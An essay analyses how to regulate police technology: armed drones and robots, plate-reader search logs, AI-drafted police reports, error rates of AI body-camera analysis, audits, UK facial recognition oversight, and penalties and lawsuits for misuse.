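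The De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act would have the FAA test how "non-lethal" drones can help police in dangerous situations. The bill was before a House committee in April 2026, when the National Police Association endorsed it. The group's summary, published in The Droning Company's *National Police Association Endorses the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act* (2026), mentions "only nonlethal devices like cameras and sensors". If the drones may carry only cameras and sensors, the programme would add fairly little, since many agencies already have waivers for drones that film emergencies. If cameras and sensors are just examples, police could argue that a Taser is nonlethal too. The bill should name the permitted equipment or prohibit the drones from carrying anything that can injure.

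A House committee used similar language in May 2026 when it said the Justice Department should let schools spend certain federal safety grants on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems", Blad reports. Such grants generally don't cover drones currently. Committee reports aren't statutes, but agencies often follow them, so federal money could pay for these systems before Congress votes on any rule for their use.

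ICE plans to buy robots whose stated purpose doesn't include force. *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (Barr, 2026) quotes a procurement notice that gives the purpose of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment". *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026) puts the value at $1 million to $2 million and says ICE intends to buy without competition. Fortune's *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (2026) gives a figure of at least $2 million. The amount may change because the notice is only a plan.

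In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The pledge is useful, but like Axon's pause, it depends on the company keeping to it. A city's ban wouldn't bind a federal agency such as ICE. ICE wants the robots for inspection, so it would give up little by banning weapons on them in both the contract and its use policy. Anyone who examined a robot could then see whether ICE had complied.

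### A ban or narrow permission

EFF wants a ban on using drones or robots to cause any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers or deliberate collisions. It also wants cities and states to stop buying weaponised machines. Both measures are necessary, because a purchase ban alone wouldn't have prevented the killing in Dallas, where officers armed a robot they owned for another purpose, and a ban on use alone would let police keep weaponised machines on hand for the next emergency.

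An auditor could enforce such a ban by checking inventories, invoices and recordings, without having to decide what officers believed. Police would still have rifles, negotiators and unarmed robots, so a ban would leave them worse off only in incidents where an armed robot would work and nothing else would. Such incidents seem to be rare. By late 2022, the only recorded killing by a police robot was the one in Dallas, and San Francisco's robots had never delivered an explosive.

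Police leaders accept that such cases are rare, and want a narrow permission for that reason. William Scott, the San Francisco chief, called lethal robots a "last resort option". Supporters on the board argued that the technology would save lives. Symon (2022) reports an angry response to the reversal, including the complaint that supervisors didn't care about risks to officers. The argument for allowing lethal robots has some merit, because a ban could mean that more people die if a gunman is shooting people from a room that officers can't enter. Something close to this happened in Dallas.

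A chief who faced such a case without any rule might also improvise, as Dallas police did. A permission written in advance could at least require a trained operator, a tested device, a named approver and a record. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University that Friedman founded, responds to the worry that regulating armed robots will make them acceptable. It argues that little prevents police from using them now, so regulation would not weaken existing limits. It still recommends a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal force by robots, partly because police oversight is weak and the law often shields officers from liability.

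A moratorium or ban seems better for most cities at present. The most important conditions for permitting force are that the threat is imminent and that alternatives have failed. These are also the hardest to check afterwards, and San Francisco's attempt left both largely to the police. The case for a ban is even stronger for less-lethal force, because officers would have far more chances to use it and could seldom say that a life depended on it. A city that still wants the option of force in rare, deadly emergencies could permit it only then and ban all other uses, but the permission will probably expand if the police alone decide what counts as an emergency.

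### Who chooses the target

So far a person has driven the robot and set off the weapon, but software could take over parts of that work. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a legal survey, notes that police robots already differ in how much they can do without human intervention. Some police drones can fly themselves and follow a person, and keeping someone in the centre of the drone's picture is much of what aiming at them requires.

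A ban on all force by police robots and drones doesn't need to define autonomy, because it applies whether an officer or a program fires the weapon. EFF has argued for covering both cases. San Francisco's narrower ban covers both only for deadly force, so it wouldn't prevent software from selecting people as targets for non-deadly force such as spray.

A conditional permission must specify which tasks software may perform. It could let a program steer, avoid walls and hold the camera steady, while requiring a person to choose the target and give a separate command for each use of force. San Francisco's draft described the robots as remotely controlled but didn't specify which tasks software could perform. The chief's approval covered "the use of robots", without naming the person they could kill or the operator who would decide.

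The operator should have to identify the person from something other than the software's label, such as seeing the weapon or hearing a description from a witness. Requiring the operator only to confirm a target that software has picked would be a weaker safeguard. Operators in London approved wrong face matches suggested by software, and a drone pilot with seconds to act would have less time than they did.

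The number of drones each pilot controls also matters. Campus Guardian Angel's response crew included five pilots when Blad described it, and Deltona alone was due to have 39 drones. Most of those drones may be parked near different classrooms, but if one pilot can launch several at once, software has to control the ones the pilot isn't watching. A rule of one pilot for each armed drone in the air would prevent that, and any breach would appear in the flight logs. The mandate should also require a machine that loses its connection to stop or land, and not carry on with the last command to use force.

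## Logs and public reports

A rule that each armed drone must have its own pilot can be enforced only if the flight log records the pilot's name. Similarly, an outsider can prove a breach of most conditions on police technology only if the log contains the fact on which the condition depends. Police systems log a lot automatically, but they often omit that fact or let officers type whatever they like in its place.

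### What a log needs to contain

For a number-plate search, these entries would let a reader prove most breaches:

| Entry | What it holds | What a reader could prove from it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The officer's own login | Who ran the search |
| Time and place | When the officer searched, which cameras, and how many days of records | A search while off duty, or one far wider than the case required |
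| Stated reason | An offence code from a fixed list | A search for an offence that the mandate doesn't cover |
| Case number | The number of an open case | That the case is closed, doesn't exist or doesn't involve the vehicle |
| Approver | A name and the time of approval | Missing or late approval |
| Version and settings | The software version, filters and any text prompt | Use of a function that nobody approved |
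| Output | The records the system returned | That an officer acted on something the system didn't report |
| Action and result | A stop, an arrest or nothing | That officers skipped a required check before acting |

The first entry can't reliably identify who ran a search if officers share logins. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a list of incidents involving plate readers, includes an Indianapolis officer charged with tracking his ex-wife more than 1,000 times through a colleague's account. The time of a search is most useful when compared with a duty roster. An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search Flock's network while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended.

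A log should also include searches that the software refused. HaveIBeenFlocked, a campaign site that collects released records, reports in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that Flock doesn't log searches it flags as problematic. If so, an officer could try one reason after another without leaving a record of the refused searches.

Entries also have to stay the same. Van Pelt claims in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* that 3% to 7% of Flock's log entries change from one day's download to the next. If so, two people who downloaded the same log on different days could have conflicting evidence.

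Few people will read the log itself, but an auditor or defence lawyer needs its record of each use to prove a particular breach. An internal report summarises the log for a police chief or oversight board, who can spot an officer with ten times as many searches as anyone else and then check that officer's entries. A public report, such as the annual ones under California's AB 481, shows residents how often police used a tool, for what purpose and with what results. That can help a council decide whether to keep the tool, but it rarely proves anything about a single search.

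### Twelve million plate searches

Flock's software prompts officers to enter a reason before each search, and until late 2025 they could type anything. EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. For about 20% of these, roughly 2.4 million, officers entered only a vague reason such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query", so nobody could assess those searches from the log.

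Officers had to enter a reason for each search, but some typed placeholders such as "TBD". Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026) reports more than 6,300 such entries. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026) describes a Goshen police officer who searched data from 82,413 cameras and gave the reason as "idk" ("I don't know"). In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice, which is suing the city. One officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

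Some officers were more candid, and their entries revealed uses that police rarely mention when they ask for the cameras:

- More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only the word "protest". Some concerned threats against marchers, but most named no offence.
- More than 80 agencies used terms for Romani people, many of them slurs, and in many cases mentioned no suspected crime, as EFF found in a separate analysis.
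- School police in Buford, Georgia, ran over 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district. EFF (2026) calculates that these were more than half of all their searches over 15 months.
- Officers at 26 agencies searched because of noise complaints.

Flock Safety replied that EFF's data covers incidents at roughly 0.48% of agencies and doesn't show a pattern. That is about 19 agencies, the same number that EFF linked to the "No Kings" protests alone, so the figure seems to leave out most of what EFF found. Most agencies don't appear in these findings, as Flock says, but an agency whose officers type "investigation" would not appear whatever it was doing.

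A careless log entry can also make a legitimate search look improper. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged one search as "Employment Background". Their chief told EFF that this was a poor choice of words and that the officer was investigating a possible breach of a protective order.

The reasons officers logged for their searches did little to expose those who stalked people. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* covers dozens of cases. Most emerged after victims complained, and only a few through internal investigations. A Milwaukee officer resigned after allegedly tracking his partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months. Both victims found the searches by looking up their own plates on HaveIBeenFlocked. Reporters exposed officers in Florida and Indiana by noticing unusual patterns in released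 logs. Repeated searches for the same plate exposed these officers, so the useful log entries were the user and the plate number.

### Case numbers and offence codes

A reviewer can't test the word "investigation" against anything, because it describes almost all police work. Free-text entries are also hard to count. Reporters at RANGE Media in Spokane, Washington, found that anyone totalling drug searches also had to look for the misspellings "drigs" and "drygs".

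A fixed offence code solves the counting problem, and an auditor can compare it with the mandate's list of permitted offences. A case number is more useful because it points the auditor to a file outside the log. Police policy in Alexandria, Virginia, required a case number or an adequate explanation. According to the Institute for Justice's database, a local newspaper found at least 56 apparent misuses there, most of which lacked the required case number or explanation. The same searches would have appeared to comply with a policy that accepted any reason.

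Flock replaced the free-text box with a list of reasons in late 2025. Many officers select "other", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO"* (2026). The ACLU objects that the list lets police choose an acceptable purpose without any check that it is true.

A list of reasons can hide misuse that free text would have exposed. The Texas deputy who searched for a woman after a suspected abortion mentioned the abortion in the reason box. Flock maintains that her family had reported her missing, which EFF disputes. If the deputy had picked "missing person" from a list, the log would not have mentioned the abortion and would have given no reason to question the search. The log should therefore include a code, a case number and a sentence in the officer's own words. The case code that Flock announced in August 2026 would provide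 part of this.

Outsiders also need to see the case number. When the Wisconsin Examiner obtained search records from its state, the case-number column was blank, so its reporters couldn't tell how many searches had a case number. Even when the number is visible, only someone with access to the case file can find out whether an officer took it from an unrelated case.

Codes let reviewers check whether a search was too broad for its purpose. Van Pelt, in *Disproportionate by Default*, calculates that officers retrieved an average of more than 18 days of a vehicle's movements. Texas state police sometimes retrieved more than 250 days for searches coded as traffic infractions. A driver's movements eight months earlier can have little bearing on a missed stop sign. A mandate could set a maximum number of days for each code, and software could enforce the limit.

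### Drafts that nobody keeps

The log for an AI-written police report has to show who wrote each sentence. EFF found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft it wrote from an officer's body-camera audio. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Suppose a signed report states that a man reached for his waistband, but nobody mentions this on the recording. If the sentence was in the software's draft, the software probably invented it and the officer failed to remove it. Otherwise, the officer added it, perhaps from memory. A defence lawyer would question the officer differently depending on which happened. Without the draft, the lawyer can't tell, and an officer caught in a mistake can blame the software.

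Prosecutors have the same difficulty. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refused to accept police reports written with AI. It cited an otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires each police agency to have a policy on AI-assisted reports. Under the policy, each report must disclose the use of AI and carry the officer's signature, which confirms that the officer has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings the software worked from.

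Police might object that officers have always thrown away rough notes, and that a lawyer could present a machine's mistake as the officer's lie. The statute partly addresses the second objection by specifying that a draft is not the officer's statement. Keeping the draft also takes none of the officer's time. One weakness is that the law requires police to keep only the first draft and the final report, so if an officer regenerates the text several times or edits it over two days, the versions in between can disappear.

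### What a defendant needs to contest an AI's account

Software may soon describe what happens in a video as well as what people say in it. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems on 27 publicly released British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. The systems listed events such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times, and transcribed the speech. The study measured how often they listed an event that the recording did not support, and how often they attributed words to the wrong kind of speaker.

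The researchers' own system did best, but 13.6% of the events it reported were unsupported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong person. The worst figures were 29.5% and 47.6%. All the systems did badly on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, which are common at protests and arrests. The record could therefore attribute another person's threat to a suspect.

According to Mustafa and Husain, someone contesting such a claim must know that AI produced it. They also need the footage, the exact interval that supposedly supports the claim, the model version, the output log, and the system's error rates in similar conditions. SB 524 would let a Californian defendant know that AI produced the claim and help to identify the footage, but it doesn't require a time for each claim, a model version or an error rate. An average error rate could also mislead a court if the recording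 was unusually noisy.

The test was a small pilot, and police have not used the video software. It measured the systems' output but did not test whether lawyers or defendants could use these records successfully. The list is still a sensible minimum, because each item helps a court answer a question it would otherwise have to leave to the police or the vendor. The paper also cites a randomised trial of a report-drafting tool that found no change in completion time.

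### Public reports that reveal little

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 relies on disclosure. The police department must publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology and invite comments. For a new technology, it must do this at least 90 days before it starts using it. The city council doesn't vote on the policy. An inspector general checks each year whether the police follow their published policies.

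The department produced 36 policies in 2021. In a November 2022 review, the inspector general found that they largely met the letter of the law but relied on general, repeated wording. One policy could cover several technologies, and the policies didn't name the outside agencies that could receive data. An inspector has little to check if a policy permits sharing with unnamed agencies for broad purposes. The act also left a gap, because it covered the unequal effects of the written policy but not those of the technology. In 2025 the council amended the act to require separate policies for distinct technologies and to give the inspector general an itemised list of them.

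Britain has a national register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Central government departments have been required to contribute since December 2024, but police forces, which are operationally independent, have not. As of 2025, the register contained only two records from police forces, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. Far more than two forces use live facial recognition, so the register contains very little information about even the best-known tool.

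The US federal government publishes much more, in yearly inventories of its agencies' AI. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these inventories, which grew from 710 entries for 2023 to 3,611 for 2025. The entries had no lasting identifiers, so the researchers had to match them by title and description to see what had changed.

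In 2024, agencies classed 272 of the systems matched between 2024 and 2025 as affecting people's rights or safety. By 2025, 44 of these had left the top category, so the agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Agencies gave no explanation for 18 of the 28 systems that moved directly to the ordinary category.

Agencies had to justify placing a system in an intermediate category, for uses that look high-impact but that the agency says are not. The Justice Department used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its entries in that category. The sentence restated the official definition of high-impact without explaining why any particular system didn't meet it.

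Answers also changed without explanation. Immigration officials used a tool called Hurricane Score to estimate how likely people were to break the terms of their release. Its entry in the 2024 inventory described a process for contesting an outcome, but according to the 2025 entry, the law ruled out an appeal. The newer entry also no longer mentioned bias as a source of error. The 2025 inventory gave no indication that the earlier account existed.

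The inventories are still useful, and fewer required answers were blank in 2025 than in 2024. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a record of every revision, a reason for each reclassification, and labels that distinguish an unanswered question from one that no longer applies. Local police reports could adopt all four at little expense. A force that dropped a tool from its annual report would then have to state whether it had stopped using the tool or only renamed it.

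### When disclosure reveals police methods

New York police opposed the POST Act for years because they thought it would show criminals and terrorists how they work. The worry is well founded for search logs. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* describes departments that released logs without removing the number plates, which exposed many active investigations. A suspect could have learned from the logs that police were looking for his car.

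Flock responded by limiting what the logs contain. Since 11 December 2025, network audit logs have omitted officers' names, number plates and vehicle descriptions, according to a police reply published by HaveIBeenFlocked. Police forces use these logs to see what other agencies did with their cameras, so the change hid evidence from overseers as well as the public. For example, an auditor in the city that owns the cameras could no longer see from these logs that one officer elsewhere had searched for the same plate 700 times.

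A blanket refusal to release records is too restrictive. For *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (2020), researchers asked ten agencies for search logs from a social media monitoring tool. Several refused, saying the logs were investigative material, although many of the searches must have concerned cases that would eventually close.

Delaying publication would protect investigations better. Auditors could see the complete log immediately, and the public could see each entry when its case closed or after a fixed period, such as six months. A judge could extend the period for a long investigation. Police have less reason to keep software versions, error rates and the number of searches for each offence secret, because these reveal nothing about a particular suspect.

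Forces could publish monthly totals without delay, but totals hide individual abuse. If an officer looked up his wife 700 times, those searches would not stand out among thousands logged as theft. Forces could keep such a pattern visible by publishing a consistent code in place of each officer's name and each plate. They would have to generate the codes with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could run every possible plate through the same formula and work out which plate each code stands for.

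Coded plates would not help people who want to know whether police tracked them. According to WDRB, a man in rural Indiana learned through a records request that police had set an alert on his car, but they refused to say who had set it, for how long or why. A mandate could entitle a vehicle's owner to those answers once the investigation ended. A stalking victim can't safely wait that long, so an auditor would need to look for repeated searches of the same plate while the full log was still confidential.

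## Audit, regulators and penalties

A log protects people only if someone outside the police compares it with the mandate and can act on what they find. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, is responsible for most of this work, and the government plans a second watchdog. In the United States, oversight varies by city and state, and relies on city auditors, inspectors general and residents willing to sue.

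### How an audit works

An audit of number-plate searches would have five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a standard, which means turning each clause of the mandate into a question with a yes or no answer, such as whether a search carried the number of an open case about a listed offence.
2. The auditor draws a sample from all the searches in a period.
3. For each search in the sample, the auditor compares the log with the case file, the duty roster and any other record that could contradict it.
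4. The report gives the size of the sample, the number of breaches and the clause that each one broke.
5. Some months later the auditor returns to check whether the force has fixed the problems.

Many audits use small samples, which can miss a lot of breaches. If 5% of searches break the rule, an audit of 30 randomly chosen searches has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of including no breaches.

| Share of uses that break the rule | Chance that a random sample of 30 includes a breach | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
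|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic limits what a force can claim from a clean audit. If an auditor checks 30 searches and finds no breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A chief could accurately announce that auditors had found nothing wrong even if nearly one search in ten broke the rules.

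Random samples are also bad at finding one persistent offender. If an officer looks up his estranged wife's plate 700 times in a log of a million searches, those searches make up 0.07% of the entries, and a random sample of 30 has about a 2% chance of including any of them. An auditor who sorted the whole log by officer and plate would find him in minutes. Auditors need random samples to estimate how common breaches are, and the sorted log to see where they cluster.

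The Metropolitan Police carried out 130 live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, few enough for an auditor to read the paperwork for every one rather than a sample.

### An audit without a standard

Suppose an auditor's sample contains 30 searches for which officers gave the reason "investigation". If the policy permits searches for any law enforcement purpose, the auditor can check that the reason box isn't empty, that the officers completed their training and that the department reviewed its policy on time. All 30 may pass. If the policy requires an open case about a listed offence, all 30 would fail until officers supplied case numbers, which the auditor could then use to open the files.

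The checks on training and reviews are worth doing, but the resulting compliance rate measures how well the department does its paperwork, not whether officers had good grounds to search for anyone.

The San Francisco city controller's surveillance audit shows how much a precise rule helps. The auditors could say exactly how late two police reports on emergency uses were because the city's ordinance sets a deadline in days. If it had required a report "promptly", they would have had to argue about what that meant.

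### Breaches that leave no trace

The figures in the sampling table hold only if the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If 5% of searches break the rule but only a fifth of those breaches can be identified from the log, the auditor can detect breaches in 1% of searches, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 drops from 79% to 26%. If none can be identified from the log, a sample of any size will produce the same clean result as an audit of a force that never broke the rule.

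Heaton (2026), in *Free to use, never approved*, summarises the ICO's findings on the Metropolitan Police's use of Auror, a platform on which shops share crime reports and security footage. The force never approved the platform, which was missing from its official list of tools, but between March 2023 and September 2024 its officers and staff opened about 500 accounts and actively used 375 of them. In the last nine months of that period, they uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. The accounts were free, and retailers encouraged officers to join to get footage. The force says its officers acted in good faith, which is plausible.

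An auditor who drew a sample from the force's approved systems would have found none of those uploads. The auditor can instead start with a sample of arrests or prosecutions, ask how police identified each suspect, and check that every use of a tool appears in a log. An auditor can also compare the force's records with the vendor's, or check network traffic and expense claims for unapproved services. These methods would still miss a search that led to nothing, unless the vendor had kept a record of it.

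### What the ICO found in police forces

The ICO audits police facial recognition against data protection law. That law requires police to show that their use of people's data is strictly necessary, proportionate, accurate and secure, but it doesn't list offences or specify who may be on a watchlist. An auditor applying it can easily find that a force has no retention schedule, but it is much harder to decide whether a particular person belonged on a watchlist.

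The first audit in the ICO's current programme covered South Wales and Gwent police in August 2025. Computer Weekly criticised the published summary for its lack of detail, since it gave the priority of the recommendations but not their content. Tim Morgan, a chief superintendent responsible for digital services in both forces, welcomed the audit as "independent assurance". Residents couldn't judge how much assurance the audit gave because they couldn't see what the forces had to fix.

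By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted all of them in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when searching stored images. The ICO wanted clearer senior oversight, better training and proper records of what personal information forces were using.

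The difference between live and retrospective use is worrying, because searches of stored images attract fewer protesters and journalists, and police run hundreds of thousands of them a year. The ICO's November 2026 audit of the Metropolitan Police showed the same difference. Of its 29 recommendations, the urgent ones concerned retrospective searches.

The number of recommendations a force receives is a poor measure of how often its officers break the rules. A force could receive 29 because its documents were out of date, even if it had never misused an image, while officers at a force with only five could be looking up their neighbours. Residents would learn more if the ICO also published how many searches it examined and how many of those lacked a lawful reason.

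Timing can also limit what an audit covers. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police had paused its cameras before the auditors arrived. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* describes a list of the force's 77 deployments that ends on 26 August, and the audit took place in November. The auditors could read records and interview staff but couldn't watch officers respond to alerts.

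In 2020 California's state auditor found more basic failures in the use of licence plate readers by the Los Angeles and Fresno police departments and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriffs' offices. State law required each agency to have a policy on the cameras, but the Los Angeles police had none. They were storing over 320 million images, 99.9% of which showed vehicles that were not on a wanted list when photographed. The agencies had also failed to audit their officers' searches of the images, so they couldn't rule out misuse.

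The Californian report gave the public more information than the South Wales summary because it listed each agency's failures and what each should do. But it also dealt mainly with the controls around the system. Outsiders can rarely learn from either kind of audit how many searches were improper.

### The plan of 4 November 2026

The British government wants Parliament to set more specific standards. It ran a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response in November. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute with "specific powers and obligations" for the police and other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies.

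A statutory code of practice would set standards for all forces, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses. Police would have to use tools that independent testers had checked for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would take over and extend the work of existing overseers. The ICO understands these to be the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras, and the Forensic Science Regulator. The Home Office adds that, in extreme cases, the watchdog could take enforcement action that might lead a court to ban a force from using the technology.

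An injunction is powerful because anyone who defies one risks punishment for contempt of court. But it is also slow and public, and a regulator that expects to work with a force for years will hesitate to seek one. The government hasn't defined what counts as an extreme case. A force that left ineligible people on one watchlist, or deployed its cameras 500 metres outside the permitted area, probably wouldn't be one. The watchdog would need lesser powers for such breaches, such as ordering a force to delete a watchlist or suspend deployments for a week.

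William Webster, the present commissioner, supports the plan but finds it short of detail. Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists seven open questions:

- Which oversight arrangements will be in the statute, and which in the code?
- How will the law measure necessity and proportionality?
- Who will decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable?
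- What will meaningful oversight look like in practice?
- How will national technical and operational standards emerge?
- How will anyone enforce the rules against businesses?
- Will the watchdog have enough resources?

What an auditor can prove will depend mostly on which rules are in statute and which are left to a code. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) points out that codes of practice are "not usually directly enforceable". A regulator normally has to show a breach of the legislation behind the code. South Wales Police had such a code before *Bridges*, and it didn't specify who could be on a watchlist. If Parliament requires only that deployments be proportionate and leaves the rest to a code, the regulator could find a clear breach of the code and still have to argue in court that the deployment was disproportionate.

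The ICO wants specific conditions in the legislation itself. It warns that a law general enough to cover every present and future biometric technology might add little to the data protection rules police must already follow. If ministers do rely on codes, the ICO would prefer that ministers, rather than the watchdog, write them and get Parliament's approval.

JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants a "technology-neutral" framework based on what a tool does, such as identifying or profiling people. Parliament could follow both this proposal and the ICO's advice, although they sound like opposites. The law could define the tools it covers broadly, so that a police force couldn't avoid it by buying a new kind of camera, and set exact conditions for each use in separate schedules. A force couldn't use a tool that had no schedule until Parliament added one.

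The two regulators might also disagree. The ICO expects to keep its role, so a police force would answer to the ICO for data protection and to the watchdog for biometrics. If the watchdog approved a match threshold that the ICO considered too inaccurate, the force would follow whichever regulator was more lenient. Formal agreements between the two bodies would help, though clear numbers in the statute would leave them less to disagree about.

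### What campaigners want instead

Campaigners agree that the existing law is inadequate but differ over what should replace it. Big Brother Watch complains in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition spread through police forces and businesses without any specific legislation. Liberty, a human rights group, would copy much of the EU's AI Act, including the requirement that an independent body approve each deployment. In an emergency, police could seek approval afterwards, but within 24 hours. Liberty also argues that the framework depends on a watchdog with real independence, money and powers.

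Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a prohibition in most cases and would limit any remaining use to very specific circumstances, under a strict legal framework with statutory oversight. Parliament would still have to define those circumstances precisely, or police could bring most deployments within them.

Computer Weekly reports that twelve groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, signed a shared list of minimum protections in mid-2026. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the November announcement didn't satisfy privacy groups, who called the cameras "an indiscriminate tool". It also reports that the minister, Sarah Jones, gave an unpaid parking fine as an example of something police shouldn't use the technology for.

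The example is a good test for the bill. English courts can issue arrest warrants for people who don't pay court fines, and the Metropolitan Police's policy allows its watchlists to include people wanted by the courts. A statute that refers only to "wanted people" could therefore permit the use that the minister ruled out. Setting a minimum level of seriousness in the section on watchlists would prevent this.

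All this depends on the Police Reform Bill, which Parliament hasn't yet seen. The government said in the King's Speech of May 2026 that the bill would contain the new framework, but on 17 November Webster was still waiting for it to be introduced. Eight days later the Home Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the Home Office for the House of Commons, opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee is asking what governance would keep police use proportionate, and is taking written evidence until 3 February.

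When the consultation began, the Home Office expected any new law to take about two years to pass, according to Computer Weekly. The forces will have their extra camera vans well before then, so the ICO will have to regulate more deployments under the present law.

### Who can set off a penalty, and how fast

An auditor's finding changes little unless it has consequences. Penalties differ in who can initiate them and how long they take.

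| Penalty | Who can set it off | How fast it bites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the tool | The force, a council, a regulator or a court | Hours if the force acts, months or years if others must | Police lose legitimate uses too, so officials hesitate |
| Exclusion of evidence | A defendant | Before or during the trial | No help to people whom police never prosecute |
| Discipline | The police chief, in some places a civilian board | Weeks to years | The force usually judges its own officers |
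| Residents' lawsuits | Anyone the law allows to sue | Often years | People rarely know that police searched for them |
| Withdrawal of funds | A council, or the body that pays a grant | The next budget, or after a formal hearing | The whole force pays for one unit's breach |
| Expiry | Nobody needs to act | On a fixed date | Legislators may renew out of habit |

A force can suspend a tool within hours, as the police chief in Mountain View did with the city's plate cameras. Regulators take longer. Metropolitan Police staff stopped using Auror in September 2024, but the ICO did not issue its reprimand and enforcement notice until October 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*).

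An enforcement notice orders a force to put something right, and the force can appeal to a tribunal. A reprimand is only formal criticism. The ICO had issued both to the same force in August 2026 over a different failure, described in Police Professional's *ICO orders MPS to improve data protection after serious disclosure breaches* (2026). In one case, an officer served unredacted court papers that gave an alleged stalker the victim's new address and phone number. Two notices and two reprimands within three months suggest that reprimands don't worry the force much, although the events behind all four happened before the first was issued.

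The ICO can also fine a police force, but the fine would come out of money for policing, and the officers responsible would pay none of it. Suspension is better targeted because it takes away the tool that the force misused.

Minnesota's law on plate readers requires each police agency to arrange an independent audit every two years. If a state official reviews the results and finds a pattern of substantial noncompliance, the official can order the agency to turn off all its readers until the state lets it start again. The official must let the agency respond first but doesn't have to go to court. The British watchdog would be much more useful with a power like this than with injunctions alone.

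### Evidence and discipline

Excluding evidence deprives police of what they searched for, and defence lawyers have a strong incentive to request it. But American courts don't exclude evidence merely because officers broke a local rule. In *Virginia v Moore* (2008), police arrested a driver for an offence that called only for a summons under state law, then searched him and found cocaine. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the cocaine because the arrest complied with the Fourth Amendment, even though it broke state law. A legislature that wants courts to exclude evidence from an unauthorised drone flight has to write that into the statute, as Ohio did for flights into homes.

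English judges have a general discretion to exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair, but they often admit relevant evidence that police obtained unlawfully. They might well admit an accurate face match from a deployment in the wrong place. Excluding evidence for any breach could let a guilty person go free because of a minor error on a form, so a statute should reserve exclusion for breaches of its main conditions, such as a missing approval.

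Neither country's rule helps a woman whose former husband tracks her car, since police have no evidence to bring to court. Her protection depends on discipline or prosecution, and vague rules weaken both. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant searched a plate database in return for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction under the federal computer fraud statute. It held that the statute punishes people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that the sergeant was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. Departments can still dismiss such an officer, and states can prosecute under their own laws. But a state that wants to punish searches for an improper purpose should explicitly make them an offence.

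### The right to sue

Lawsuits let residents act when the police, the council and the regulator don't. California's plate-reader law, SB 34, gives people a fairly strong right to sue. Someone harmed by a violation can claim at least $2,500 in damages without proving a financial loss of that size, and can ask for a court order to stop the practice. In 2021 activists sued the sheriff of Marin County for sharing plate data with agencies outside the state, and the sheriff agreed to stop in a settlement the next year.

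That case was easier to bring than most because the sharing was a standing arrangement that outsiders could discover. A driver whom one officer looked up improperly would have to learn of the search before suing. The right to sue is therefore more useful where the mandate also requires the police to notify people, or at least to answer their questions after an investigation ends.

An exception in the wording can also defeat a lawsuit. In 2020 three protesters sued San Francisco because police had watched demonstrations through a business district's camera network without the Board of Supervisors' approval. The city's surveillance ordinance required that approval, but it let departments keep using technology they already had. In 2022 a judge ruled for the city because police had used the same network for about a day around the 2019 Pride parade, before the ordinance took effect.

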